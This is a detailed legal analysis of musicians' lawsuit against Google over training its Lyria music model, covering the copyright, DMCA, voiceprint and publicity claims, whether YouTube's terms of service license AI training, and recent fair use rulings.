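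The plaintiffs also make an argument about competition. YouTube hosts their songs, offers video makers AI music through Dream Track, and runs the recommendations that decide which music people hear. The plaintiffs say Google therefore controls the catalogue, the AI music that can replace it, and how music reaches listeners. They offer no evidence that YouTube has favoured Lyria's music over theirs, but Fiennes could lose a commission to a free soundtrack even without such favouritism.

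Loevy & Loevy also point out that four researchers whom Google credited as core contributors to the first Lyria left within months and founded Udio, which the record companies then sued. The lawyers argue that Google watched this happen and must have understood the risk. Google certainly knew about the lawsuit, but Udio assembled its own training data after the four had left, so Udio's choices are weak evidence of Google's choices.

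### Copying by Google, and copying by its users

The first four claims are for direct infringement: copying recordings, distributing them, copying lyrics, and copying the music of the compositions. Google (2026) responded on 8 June with a 31-page memorandum. Apart from the YouTube licence, Google's only specific answer to these claims is that five of the plaintiffs had not registered their copyrights.

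A copyright owner generally has to register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing over it, and the Supreme Court held in 2019 that applying is not enough. The complaint has placeholders where the registration details for Mell and the four members of Directrix should be, with a note that the plaintiffs "have filed or will promptly file" applications. Google has a good argument that these five sued too early. But it did not raise this objection to the works of Kogon, Woulard and his band's company, the Burjeks or Fiennes, so the argument could narrow the case but not end it.

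The claims about Lyria's users are much weaker. A company can be liable for contributory infringement if it helps others infringe. The plaintiffs argued that Google supplied the software, servers and sharing features even though it knew its tools could produce infringing songs. As evidence, they cited its admission that its filters "might not be foolproof". Nineteen days after they sued, the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. The court held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

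The plaintiffs' theory that Google knew about infringement and assisted it does not meet that test. Google tells users that Lyria is for original expression and checks its output against existing songs, which is close to the opposite of encouraging infringement. The plaintiffs could reply that Cox merely carried its customers' data, whereas Google's own computers generate the music. That might support a claim that Google itself infringes when Lyria produces a copy, but it doesn't show that Google encouraged anyone else to infringe.

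Google's simpler answer to this claim, and to the related claim of vicarious infringement, is that the plaintiffs have not described any output that resembles one of their songs. Both claims require that a user actually infringed. Vicarious infringement also requires that Google could control the infringement and profited directly from it. The plaintiffs had only 16 days to look for a similar output before suing over Lyria 3, so one may still exist, but a court can't assess similarity without it.

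### Missing names and locked files

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, forbids anyone to remove copyright management information if they know, or have reason to know, that this will help or hide infringement. It also forbids knowingly attaching false copyright management information in order to help or hide infringement. The plaintiffs allege that Google did both. They say that it stripped their names from the training files and that ProducerAI then displayed users as the creators and owners of the generated songs.

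These claims could be especially valuable to musicians who did not register their work in time. For ordinary infringement, those musicians cannot get statutory damages and must prove their actual losses or Google's profits. Loevy & Loevy argue that the registration rule does not limit DMCA damages. At the minimum of $2,500 per violation, stripping the information from 100 songs would cost Google $250,000.

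Google objected that the plaintiffs didn't specify what information each file contained or when it disappeared. It also pointed out that the training copies, as the plaintiffs describe them, are short clips turned into codes, and cited decisions that require an identical copy. Finally, it argued that an automated process applied to every file does not suggest an intention to hide anyone's ownership. To support this, it cited Content ID as evidence that it helps musicians find infringing music.

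The plaintiffs could probably fix the first objection, since they should know what data they or their distributors put in their files. The second is more serious. One decision Google cited is a trial court's ruling in a case against GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, and a federal appeals court has since ruled in that case. In October the AI company Anthropic cited the appeal ruling when it asked a court to dismiss a similar DMCA claim by BMG, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). That suggests the appeal helped AI companies, but the ruling came from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, so it does not bind a judge in Illinois.

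The third DMCA claim is the most speculative in the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that Google, or suppliers working for it, broke the encryption on Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal, Amazon Music and Deezer to obtain recordings. They name no supplier, software or incident. Google replied that it had no reason to do this because the musicians had given it the songs through YouTube.

The plaintiffs' argument about YouTube supports that reply. Their lawyers write in the complaint that third-party start-ups have to scrape or rip music from other services, whereas Google could extract it "from within its own infrastructure". If so, Google had little need to decrypt a stream from Spotify. The claim would make more sense for songs that were never on YouTube. Mell might have some, since the lawyers list Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon, Pandora and Tidal when describing his music, but not YouTube. But they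 later write that all the plaintiffs' works were available there.

### Reputations and voices

The false endorsement claim concerns artists' identities. Google has said that when a prompt names an artist, Lyria treats the name as "broad creative inspiration" and makes something in a similar style or mood. The plaintiffs argue that listeners may think the named artist approved the result. They also argue that the public learned to expect such approval from Dream Track, whose stars had consented.

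Google answered that the plaintiffs had not found one confused listener or one confusing track, and that their voices were not well known enough to be recognised. The argument is unkind but probably good, because a listener has to recognise a singer before mistakenly believing that the singer endorsed a song. The claim would therefore suit Charli XCX better than the Burjeks. The plaintiffs also don't report that anyone has asked Lyria for a song in the style of Davo Sounds.

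A separate false advertising claim is more relevant to the training data. The plaintiffs allege that Google misled the public when it said it trained only on music it had "a right to use". Google replied that they had not shown that this statement deceived any customer or lost them any work. That may be enough to defeat the claim, since a company choosing free music probably cares more about the price than about Google's statement on training. The court could therefore reject the claim without deciding whether the statement is true.

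The most unusual claim is under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint, a record of the features that distinguish one person's voice from another's. The seven plaintiffs who bring this claim live in Illinois. They argue that Google could not have trained Lyria to sing in a "gravelly" or "breathy" voice without extracting such features from real singers. They cite ProducerAI's privacy notice, which states that the service may extract a "biometric voiceprint" from a vocal recording.

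Google pointed out that the notice covers recordings that ProducerAI's users upload, so it may not be the admission it appears to be. A tool that processes a user's singing may need a description of that person's voice, but a model can learn what "breathy" means from thousands of singers without keeping a profile of each. Google also asked how the remaining data could identify anyone if, as the plaintiffs allege, its pipeline stripped out the artists' names and mixed all the recordings together.

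Google's argument about its open model, Magenta RealTime, is much less persuasive. Google noted that anyone can inspect the model and that the plaintiffs had found no voiceprint in it. But Google trained it mostly on instrumental stock music, so finding no singers' voiceprints there is very weak evidence about a model that sings full songs.

A 2024 ruling by Judge Harjani favours Google. He dismissed a claim under the same act against X, formerly Twitter, over software that turns each uploaded photo into a unique code. He found that making a code for a whole photo does not necessarily involve scanning the faces in it. Google argued that Lyria's ability to produce realistic vocals likewise does not show that the company extracted a voiceprint from any plaintiff's recordings. But a judge has refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Suno over AI voiceprints and likenesses. *16 Artists Join Suno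 Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reported that the country group The Chicks and 15 other artists have since joined the songwriter Jason Isbell in that case. Well-known singers can more easily argue that listeners would recognise their voices, though this matters more for a claim about likenesses than for one about voiceprints.

The Illinois plaintiffs also sued under the state's right of publicity law, which the legislature amended in 2024 to cover AI-made "digital replicas" of a person's voice. Google replied that the plaintiffs hadn't identified any such replica, and that Lyria delivers each track only to the user who asked for it, not to the general public. The argument about delivery is weaker for ProducerAI, where users can publish their songs on open pages. The lack of an identified example is a gap in all the claims about output.

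### Is it only a hypothesis that Google used these songs?

Google told the court that the plaintiffs' only basis for alleging it used their works was that the works were on YouTube while it was developing Lyria. This understates their case a little, because they also cite the Billboard report and the research papers, which describe collecting tens of millions of music videos. But none of these sources identifies a song by any of the plaintiffs, so "hypothesis" is a fair description of what they had in March.

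"Unsupported" is harder to justify. The plaintiffs had evidence that Google gathered music on a very large scale, that it had a ready supply of their songs, and that it offered no way to opt out. Scale alone doesn't make the use of any particular song likely, but a musician with a large catalogue needs only one song in the collection to have a claim. Fiennes co-wrote more than 80 songs for *Freefonix*, a children's series whose episodes are all on YouTube. Suppose that each of 80 songs had a one per cent chance of being included, independently of the others. The chance that at least one was included would be:

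1 − 0.99^80 = about 55 per cent

The one per cent is only an illustration, and the songs are not independent, since Google might have taken or skipped the whole series. Still, the calculation shows why a musician's claim can be much more plausible than a claim about any one song.

At this stage, the plaintiffs only have to allege facts that would make a plausible claim if true, not prove their case. Google evidently saw the limits of its "hypothesis" point, because it put the phrase in its introduction but did not develop it into a separate argument against the direct infringement claims. Google also did not deny using the plaintiffs' songs, although such a motion does not require a denial.

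A California court's September 2025 ruling in a separate copyright case over Google's AI models is of limited help here. Judge Harjani does not have to follow it, because one trial court does not bind another, and evidence about a different model's training data would not establish what Google used to train Lyria 3.

In autumn 2026, courts let YouTube creators proceed with lawsuits against Apple and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Unlike those companies, Google runs YouTube and received the uploads directly from its users, which makes its access to the plaintiffs' songs easier to prove. But those uploads also came with the licence on which Google bases its main defence.

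If the direct infringement claims survive, the plaintiffs can ask for Google's dataset lists and the logs of what entered its training collection. Loevy & Loevy say that whether a song is in a dataset is a "binary factual question", which is nearly true if the recording is complete and correctly labelled.

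## Do YouTube's terms of service let Google train on uploaded songs?

YouTube's terms may let Google train on a song if one musician owns every right in it and uploaded it personally. Uploaders give YouTube a broad, free licence, and Google argues that this covers training Lyria. The musicians suing Google reply that they licensed a video platform, not a competing music generator. The wording of the licence clause partly supports each side. Many songs also have owners who never accepted YouTube's terms, and Google would need another contract or a legal exception to train on those songs. Web searches up to early December 2026 found no ruling on the question.

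### What uploaders agree to

Under YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), the version now in force, the uploader keeps ownership of a song but must give YouTube a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable license" covering it. The table explains the clause's main words.

| Wording | Meaning | Consequence if the clause covers training |
|---|---|---|
| "worldwide" | No limit by country | Google could copy the song in any of its data centres |
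| "non-exclusive" | The owner can license other people too | The musician could still sell a training licence to another company |
| "royalty-free" | YouTube owes nothing for the licence itself | Google would owe no fee for training |
| "sublicensable and transferable" | YouTube can pass the permission on | YouTube might be able to let another company train on the song |
| "reproduce" | Make copies | Google could make the copies that training requires |
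| "prepare derivative works" | Make new works based on the song, such as a remix | Google would have an answer if a court treated the model or its output as based on the song |
| "Affiliates" | The other companies in the Alphabet group, "now or in the future" | Google DeepMind could use the song whichever Alphabet company it belongs to |

Musicians who earn advertising money from YouTube do so under separate agreements, such as its Partner Program.

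The grant lets YouTube use the song only "in connection with the Service and YouTube's (and its successors' and Affiliates') business". "Service" means the YouTube platform and the products and features offered as part of it. The terms do not mention AI or model training, so the answer depends mostly on how a court reads the quoted phrase.

Much depends on how the word "and" is read. If a use need only relate to the business, almost anything Google does qualifies. If it must relate to both the platform and the business, Google could perhaps train a model for Dream Track, which is part of YouTube, but not one for the Gemini app or for sale to games studios. Lyria 3 is used for all of these, so a court might have to decide whether one permitted purpose is enough.

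The current terms define "YouTube" as Google LLC, the company the musicians are suing, so Google could also argue that "YouTube's business" means everything Google LLC does, from web search to Gemini. Its brief does not make this argument explicitly, and it describes Google as one of YouTube's affiliates.

Two other passages help Google. The clause gives promoting and redistributing the Service as an example of permitted use, but the terms define "including" as "including but not limited to", so permitted use isn't limited to that example. The terms also give other users a licence to each song, but state that this licence does not let them use the song "independent of the Service". YouTube's own licence has no such restriction, which suggests that the omission was deliberate.

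If any Google business counts, Google could also use Magnus Fiennes's music in an advertisement for its phones, or sell Sam Kogon's recordings in an online shop, without paying either of them. Few people who upload a video would expect that. This reading would also make the words "in connection with the Service" redundant, and courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect. The one passage on automated analysis of uploads is about detecting infringement and abuse, such as spam and malware, which is very different from training a model to generate songs.

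A musician who objects can delete the song, but the licence continues for "a commercially reasonable period" afterwards, and YouTube may keep a copy on its servers as long as it does not display, distribute or perform it. The terms do not specify whether Google may train on a copy it has kept, and they do not cover models already trained on the song.

Other parts of the contract could matter if a court applied them to Lyria. One clause caps the liability of YouTube and its affiliates for claims relating to the Service at $500 or the amount YouTube paid the user over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Statutory damages for a single infringed work can reach $150,000. The terms also require users to bring such claims within a year, in Santa Clara County, California. The musicians sued in Chicago, but Google's motion does not rely on the venue requirement or any of the other limits.

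### What earlier uploaders agreed to

Some of the plaintiffs may have joined YouTube long before 2023. *Declaration of Andrew H. Schapiro in Support of Google LLC's Motion* (Schapiro, 2026), by Google's lead lawyer, includes five versions of the terms, from 2008, 2012, 2019, 2022 and 2023. Google argues that the differences are slight. This is right for the core of the license grant, where the wording from "worldwide" to "transferable" is nearly identical in all the versions Google quotes.

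The surrounding words changed more. YouTube's *Terms of Service* dated 9 June 2010 were still on the site in August 2017, so they are probably the text that Google filed as its 2012 version. They include a second, narrower grant, in which the uploader licenses copyright and other rights to YouTube "for publication on the Service". A musician could argue that publication was the purpose of the whole arrangement, although the broader grant follows directly and also covers the business of YouTube's "affiliates", which the 2010 text does not define. By 2021, YouTube had named Google LLC as the provider of the service and defined "Affiliates" as the other Alphabet companies.

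Google's quotations from the 2008 and 2012 versions leave out words that the musicians rely on. In its brief, Google quotes the licence as applying "in connection with … YouTube's (and its … affiliates') business". Where Google put the first ellipsis, an early version of the clause reproduced by Columbia Law School's Kernochan Center has "the YouTube Website and", and the 2010 version has "the Service and". The musicians also quote the clause selectively, according to the legal news service MLex's summary of their brief. They quote "in connection with the service" and leave out the reference to YouTube's business.

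YouTube's early explanation of the clause favours the musicians. In a blog post from July 2006, a few months before Google bought the site, YouTube (2006) told users that it needed the right to syndicate their videos so that people could embed them on other websites and software could connect to YouTube. It added that once a user removed a video, "we cannot do a thing with that content". The post is good evidence of why YouTube wanted such broad wording, but weaker evidence of what somebody agreed to in 2019, because it is not part of the contract and few musicians are likely to have read it.

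Google answers any differences between versions of the terms by saying that users agreed in advance to be bound by later changes. The 2010 terms did provide for this, and treated continued use of YouTube as acceptance. A musician who uploaded a song in 2012 and never used YouTube again has some basis for arguing that the old terms still apply, but the argument is much weaker for one who kept posting videos.

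### Google's motion of 8 June

Google's first argument in its motion to dismiss is that the licence in YouTube's terms "defeats" the musicians' claims, though the argument takes up little more than a page. Google says each musician chose to make songs available on YouTube and so accepted the terms, which gave Google permission to copy the songs and use them in its business. It argues that training Lyria is part of that business, and that an owner who has licensed a use cannot sue the licensee for it.

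Google made an exception only for the voiceprint claim under Illinois law, which it accepted falls outside the licence. It argued instead that federal copyright law overrides that claim.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally looks only at the complaint. Google says the judge can consider YouTube's terms because the musicians' complaint repeatedly refers to them. It cites two cases, from 2020 and 2022, in which courts relied on the same terms to dismiss claims, and says the 2022 case involved the same licence wording. Google's description of the cases does not mention AI training, so they bear more on whether the licence is binding than on what it covers.

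The motion does not argue fair use. The *Joint Initial Status Report* by the lawyers for both sides (Kimbarovsky, Schapiro and colleagues, 2026) lists the defences Google expected to raise, with the licence first and fair use sixth and last. Google need not doubt its fair use argument to put the licence first. Fair use depends on facts such as the effect on the market, which a judge can seldom settle from a complaint, whereas a licence is a document that anyone can read. Winning on the licence would also spare Google having to show what it trained on.

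Google still hasn't confirmed that it used any YouTube music for Lyria. For his Verge report *Google won't just admit it's feeding YouTube creators to its music AI*, O'Brien (2026) asked the company whether it had trained Lyria 3 on YouTube videos, and it declined to comment. O'Brien thought it safe to assume that it had, given what Google had said about its other models. He cited an April 2024 interview in which YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said that "some portion" of the site's videos might be used to train models like Gemini. He also quoted a YouTube blog post from later that year, in which the company said it used uploads to improve its products "across YouTube and Google, including through machine learning and AI applications".

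The blog post shows that Google interpreted its rights broadly well before anyone sued over Lyria. It is weak evidence that uploaders had agreed, since many of them posted their songs years before it was published.

Complete Music Update objected that Google was using its own secrecy against the musicians, who can only guess whether it trained on their songs. They could also lose the case because of the licence and never find out whether it did.

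### The musicians' opposition

The musicians filed their answer in late June. According to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026), they mainly argued that permission to use songs in connection with the service does not extend to training a commercial generator on whole catalogues when it competes with the musicians who made them. Their other main argument disputes whether there is proof that they accepted the licence at all.

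The argument about scope is strongest for the uses of Lyria least connected to YouTube. For example, a company that buys background music through Google Cloud may never visit YouTube, and the sale brings a musician no viewers. The argument is weaker for Dream Track, which is a YouTube tool, so musicians have to rely more on the fact that it competes with them. That competition may be unfair, but the clause does not forbid it. The clause also does not become narrower just because nobody foresaw the new use when they uploaded.

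California law governs the terms, and California courts are fairly willing to consider evidence from outside a contract to work out what unclear words meant. If doubt remains, they generally read the words against the party that wrote them, in this case YouTube. Both rules would help the musicians, but only if the judge finds the clause unclear, and Google says it is clear.

MLex's summary of the musicians' argument about proof is unclear. It could mean that they deny uploading any of the songs themselves, or only that they have never admitted it. The second reading fits better, because MLex also reports their objection that a declaration by Google's lawyer is not an admission of "assent, version, authority or scope". By this argument, Google would have to show that a particular person with the power to license the song agreed to a particular version of the terms, and that this agreement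 permitted training.

Google's filings do not show that the musicians uploaded the songs themselves. Schapiro attached the contracts but did not state who uploaded which song, from which account or on what date. Google's brief mentions "Plaintiffs who agreed to the 2008 and 2012 versions" without naming them. It cites the complaint as evidence that the musicians uploaded the audio files, but the passage it quotes says only that the songs were "commercially available on YouTube", which could also be true if a distributor had uploaded them.

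Google presumably has account records that would answer much of this. It may have left them out of its motion because a judge could not easily consider them at this stage. But in May, twelve days before Google filed the motion, its lawyers signed the *Joint Initial Status Report*, which lists as a major factual issue whether any of the musicians uploaded their work and agreed to the terms. That is awkward for Google because its June motion asks the judge to treat the issue as settled.

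In July, Google replied that the musicians do not dispute choosing to distribute and market their songs on YouTube under a broad licence, according to MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims over YouTube uploads* (2026). Google also said that the musicians' attempt to narrow the licence contradicts its plain terms. But musicians may choose to distribute songs on YouTube without accepting its standard terms. For example, someone who pays a distributor to send a track to every streaming service, including YouTube, may never have clicked on anything on YouTube.

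### One song, two writers and a distributor

Suppose Ana and Ben write a song together. Ana sings it for a small label, which owns the recording. She keeps her half of the composition, and Ben transfers his to a publisher. The label hires a distributor, which uploads the track to an ordinary YouTube channel under the standard terms. The distributor owns no part of the song, so it can license only what the owners have allowed.

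| Right | Owner | Could the distributor license it for training? |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | The label | Only if its contract with the label goes that far |
| Ana's half of the composition | Ana | Only if she agreed, directly or through the label |
| Ben's half of the composition | Ben's publisher | Only if the publisher agreed, or perhaps through Ana |

A contract that lets the distributor put the track on YouTube and collect the income does not obviously let it authorise AI training. Even if the distributor accepted YouTube's terms, it cannot give away rights that the label kept. The terms make uploaders responsible for having permission to use other people's material and require them to cover YouTube's losses if they break this rule. Google might therefore be able to recover money from the distributor, but that would not give Google a licence, and the label could still sue it.

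YouTube's 2010 terms dealt with this problem more directly by requiring anyone who uploaded other people's material to be entitled "to grant YouTube all of the license rights granted herein". The current terms require only the owner's permission or some other legal entitlement. A label's permission to upload a song would seem to satisfy that, even if the label never agreed to training.

Co-ownership makes the composition more complicated. In the United States, one co-owner of a jointly written song can usually grant a non-exclusive licence to the whole song without asking the other, but must share any profit. YouTube's licence is non-exclusive, so if Ana agreed to the upload on YouTube's terms, Google could argue that she had licensed Ben's half as well. Ben's publisher would receive nothing, because the licence is royalty-free. In Britain all the co-owners normally have to agree, so YouTube's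 "worldwide" licence might not cover the song there.

The result also depends on who uploads the track. If Ana posts it on her own channel, she can license her share of the composition but not the label's recording, and a fan who posts it can license neither. Many distributors deliver tracks under a negotiated contract with YouTube. In that case, the contract governs what Google may do, and the standard clause may not apply. The same recording could be on YouTube in all three ways, so Google would need to know which copy it had used.

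YouTube has claimed licences through people acting for a musician before. In a brief against the composer Maria Schneider, YouTube (2022) claimed a licence to the works that "She and Her Agents" had uploaded, and another, through her publisher, to all her compositions. It will probably make a similar argument about musicians who used distributors. But it would then have to show what each agent had the authority to agree to, which is hard for a class that might include thousands of people.

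The clause is therefore most dangerous to musicians who work alone. If they own all the rights to a song and upload it themselves, they cannot argue that Google also needed permission from a label or co-writer. But Fiennes co-wrote songs for *Freefonix*, and if a production company put the episodes on YouTube, Google would need to show that the company could license his songs for training.

### The setting for outside companies

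In December 2024 YouTube introduced a setting, off by default, that lets creators allow outside companies to train AI models on their videos. The setting does not apply to Google, which continued to use uploads for its own models. A musician who leaves the setting off could easily believe they had opted out of Lyria when they had not.

The setting also doesn't provide most of what the musicians in this case want. Turning it on does not entitle anyone to payment, and leaving it off does not affect models that a company has already trained. Songwriters whose work appears on someone else's channel also can't control that channel's settings.

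YouTube's policy on AI training by other companies may nevertheless help the musicians' argument about the clause. The licence is "sublicensable", so if it covers training for any Google business, YouTube could arguably sell training rights to other companies without asking creators. But YouTube does ask them, and treats no answer as a refusal, which suggests it did not think uploading a video was enough to authorise AI training by any company it chose.

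Google could reasonably reply that a company with no duty to ask permission might still ask, to keep its creators happy. Creators are more likely to be upset by a competitor training on their videos than by YouTube using them to improve its own tools. The setting also arrived after many of the uploads, so it is weak evidence of what people understood when they accepted the terms. A judge who found the clause unclear might give the setting some weight, but could not use it to override clear wording.

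### Where the motion stands

The motion was probably still pending in early December 2026. Web searches found no step in the case after Google's July reply and no report of a decision by Judge Harjani, but they did not include the court's docket, so a ruling may have gone unreported.

Google has a serious argument about what the clause means, but a weaker argument for dismissing the case at this stage. A licence is a defence, so a judge can dismiss a claim because of it only if the complaint and the documents it relies on leave no real doubt that the licence applies. The parties disagree about what "in connection with the Service" means and about who accepted the terms. Even if the judge accepts Google's reading of the clause, the judge could still want evidence that each plaintiff agreed to it.

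If the judge dismisses the copying claims because of the licence, Google will not need a fair use defence against these musicians. Other companies could benefit too, since many websites have broad licences in their terms. If he rejects Google's reading of the licence outright, Google will have to rely on fair use for their songs. If he decides he needs more facts, Google can raise the licence again later, with its account records as evidence.

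In May, Google said it would ask the court to pause discovery, when the two sides must hand over evidence, until the judge had ruled on its motion. The musicians said they would oppose this. Web searches did not show whether the court paused discovery. If it did, Google has not yet had to tell the musicians' lawyers, let alone the public, whether their clients' songs were in the training data.

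## Does copyright law allow training without a licence?

No US court is known to have decided whether a company may train a music generator on songs without permission. American judges have accepted fair use for language models trained on books and rejected it for a legal search tool. A Munich court, applying both German and American law, ruled on 31 July 2026 that Suno had infringed the copyright in six well-known songs. Each decision depended on the kind of facts that Google has not disclosed about Lyria 3, such as where it got the recordings.

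### When Google would need a legal exception

Google must rely on "applicable law" for any song that neither YouTube's terms nor a partner agreement covers. That could be a track copied from the open web, a fan's upload of someone else's record, or a composition whose publisher never agreed to training. If Judge Harjani rejects Google's reading of the YouTube licence, many more uploads will fall into this group.

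Copyright law differs by country, so the answer depends largely on where Google copied music for training. Google has not said where it trained Lyria 3. The most likely place is the United States, where the relevant exception is fair use. Judges there consider four factors listed in the Copyright Act, which have no fixed weights.

| Factor | What helps Google | What helps the musicians |
|---|---|---|
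| Purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial | The software learns patterns in order to make new songs | Google sells the results, and people use them as they use other songs |
| Nature of the work | Most of the songs were probably already published | Songs are highly creative, and copyright protects creative work more strongly than facts |
| Amount used | Users never hear the training copies | Developers usually copy whole recordings |
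| Effect on the market for the work, or on its value | A new song in a similar style does not replace one particular original | Cheap new songs can take commissions and fees from musicians |

The first and last factors usually matter most. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. The Supreme Court narrowed this test in 2023, when it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of Prince based on a photograph. Warhol had changed the photograph a great deal, but the foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine, much as a photographer would license a photograph. Google would therefore want a judge to see training as the analysis of recordings, while the musicians would describe the whole project as using music to make more music.

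### Two California judges and the flood of new works

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on fair use within days of each other. William Alsup decided that Anthropic could train its language models on books, and Vince Chhabria decided the same for Meta. Both considered the training highly transformative, but they disagreed about whether authors can object to the large amount of competing writing that such models make possible.

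Alsup wrote that copyright does not protect authors against competition. He compared their complaint about AI-generated works to a fear that teaching schoolchildren to write well would cause "an explosion of competing works", as Music Business Worldwide reported. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can produce far more than any class of schoolchildren. He regarded a flood of AI-generated works as a real form of market harm, often called market dilution, and expected it to defeat a fair use defence in many cases. Meta won largely because the authors suing it had brought almost no evidence of such harm.

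Musicians could therefore make good use of Chhabria's reasoning even though Meta won, but they would need the evidence that those authors lacked. Streaming figures may not supply it. AI tracks account for at most 3 per cent of listening on Deezer, and up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, according to The Next Web. If the same rate of fraud applied to that 3 per cent, genuine listening would be:

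3% × 15% = 0.45% of all streams

That is a small loss for musicians who live on streaming income. Composers of background music might have a better case, because a client who generates a soundtrack doesn't also commission one. Google could add that US law lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording, so the recording right isn't meant to prevent competition from sound-alikes. That argument would be weaker against songwriters.

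In both California cases, the authors who sued had not shown that the models gave users copies of their books. Alsup indicated that he would have viewed infringing output differently. If someone found a Lyria track that closely copied a song in its training data, Google could rely much less on either ruling.

Alsup also refused to excuse Anthropic's downloading of pirated books. The company settled that part of the case for about $3,000 a book across roughly 482,000 books, and a court approved the deal on 20 July 2026, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026). Google is in a stronger position here because users uploaded the files to YouTube themselves, but some of them were fans posting records they didn't own. US law protects YouTube from much of the liability for hosting such uploads, but it is doubtful that this protection also covers copies Google makes for its own training. It is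 also not known whether Google took any music from elsewhere.

In May 2025, a month before the two rulings, the US Copyright Office sided with creators on dilution in a pre-publication version of its report *Generative AI Training*. Using music as an example, the Office argued that a model trained on recordings to generate new ones is aimed at the same market and listeners, so the use is "at best, modestly transformative". It saw a stronger case for training a model on the same recordings to remove distortion. Lyria generates new music, so the first example applies to it.

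The Office also thought that fair use is harder to claim when a developer could have bought a licence. Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count lost training fees as harm, because a fee is owed only if the use is not fair. Their logic is sound, but music now has a market in training licences, including the majors' deals with Suno and Udio. In July 2026 GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and publishers, began offering developers a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*. If each file lasted three minutes, the set would total 8,900 hours, or about 3 per cent of what Google used for MusicLM. A developer who wanted more would have to negotiate with many owners. The Office's opinions do not bind judges, who may agree with Alsup.

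### The appeal ruling against ROSS

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took a stricter view of training. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. A contractor working for ROSS turned thousands of headnotes into questions and wrote memos that paired each question with passages from judgments, labelled from great to irrelevant. ROSS trained its software on about 25,000 of these memos. The search engine showed customers only extracts from judgments, which anyone may copy, and no headnotes.

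In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that ROSS's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had argued that training gave the headnotes a new purpose. The judges saw at most a slight difference in purpose, since Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, they called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

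The second factor slightly favoured ROSS, because headnotes are largely factual. On the third, ROSS pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but the judges replied that it had not needed any, because it could have written its questions from about ten million free judgments. It had used the headnotes because they were quicker. Brinsa quotes the judges as writing, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying". The fourth factor counted against ROSS because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

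Much of this reasoning would hurt Google. Lyria is trained on music to generate music, and songs are far more creative than headnotes. The point about necessity also works against Google, because it trained Magenta RealTime on stock music and a court might ask why Lyria 3 needed anything else. Google could answer that stock libraries contain too little singing in too few styles, but it would then have to explain why it could not license the other music it needed.

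But the court noted that ROSS's system was "not a generative AI" and created no new expression. Google could argue that writing a new song transforms the source material more than retrieving an existing paragraph does. The musicians could reply that this difference favours them, because ROSS never gave its customers a rival headnote, while every Lyria track is music that someone might use instead of theirs.

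The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, responded to the ruling with *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use. Lawyers expected other parties to test its reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Judge Harjani does not have to follow the ruling, because Illinois is in a different circuit.

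### The American music cases, and Tony Justice's

Web searches found no US ruling on fair use for a music generator, and the timetables make one unlikely before 2027. In Universal and Sony's case against Suno, the date for the deciding motions had slipped to 8 January 2027 by March 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). It has since moved to April 2027. We Rave You (2026) reported that a fair use ruling in Sony's first case against Udio was expected in summer 2026. But on 1 December 2026 that court was still ordering Udio to hand over a sample of its logs, so it had probably not ruled yet.

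A lawsuit over lyrics may produce an answer sooner. In *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in March, music publishers asked a California judge, Eumi Lee, to reject Anthropic's fair use defence, and the court scheduled a hearing for 15 July. The decision would be relevant to Lyria, which also writes lyrics, although Google has not said how the model learned to. Lee is also hearing a separate copyright case against Google over its AI models. A fair use ruling in that case would show how a court treats Google as a defendant, but Google may have acquired the training data at issue quite differently from the music it used to train Lyria.

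The most relevant recent order for independent musicians came in a lawsuit that Tony Justice, a truck driver and country singer, filed against Suno in June 2025. Dynamoi's *AI Fair Use Rulings Give Music Labels New Ammunition vs Suno* (2025) says he cited the Copyright Office's views on training. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno* reported that Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV let most of the case go ahead on 20 August 2026. Suno had not challenged the claim that it copied Justice's songs for training. Saylor dismissed only a claim under a Tennessee consumer law, which Justice's lawyers said they had cited by mistake.

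One of the two challenged claims that survived is that Suno's output copies protected parts of the plaintiffs' songs. The complaint does not identify any such track, but it gives about 100 examples of output resembling other people's songs and quotes remarks by Suno's chief executive about the model's ability to replicate real songs. Saylor found it plausible that Suno had also produced tracks similar to Justice's, and wrote that there is "no categorical requirement" to present one at this stage.

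The musicians suing Google can use that sentence, because Google wants their output claims dismissed over the same gap. They would still need a substitute for Justice's 100 examples, since a general fear that Lyria might copy a song is much weaker than a long list of songs that a generator appears to have copied. Saylor sits in Massachusetts, so Judge Harjani is also free to disagree with him.

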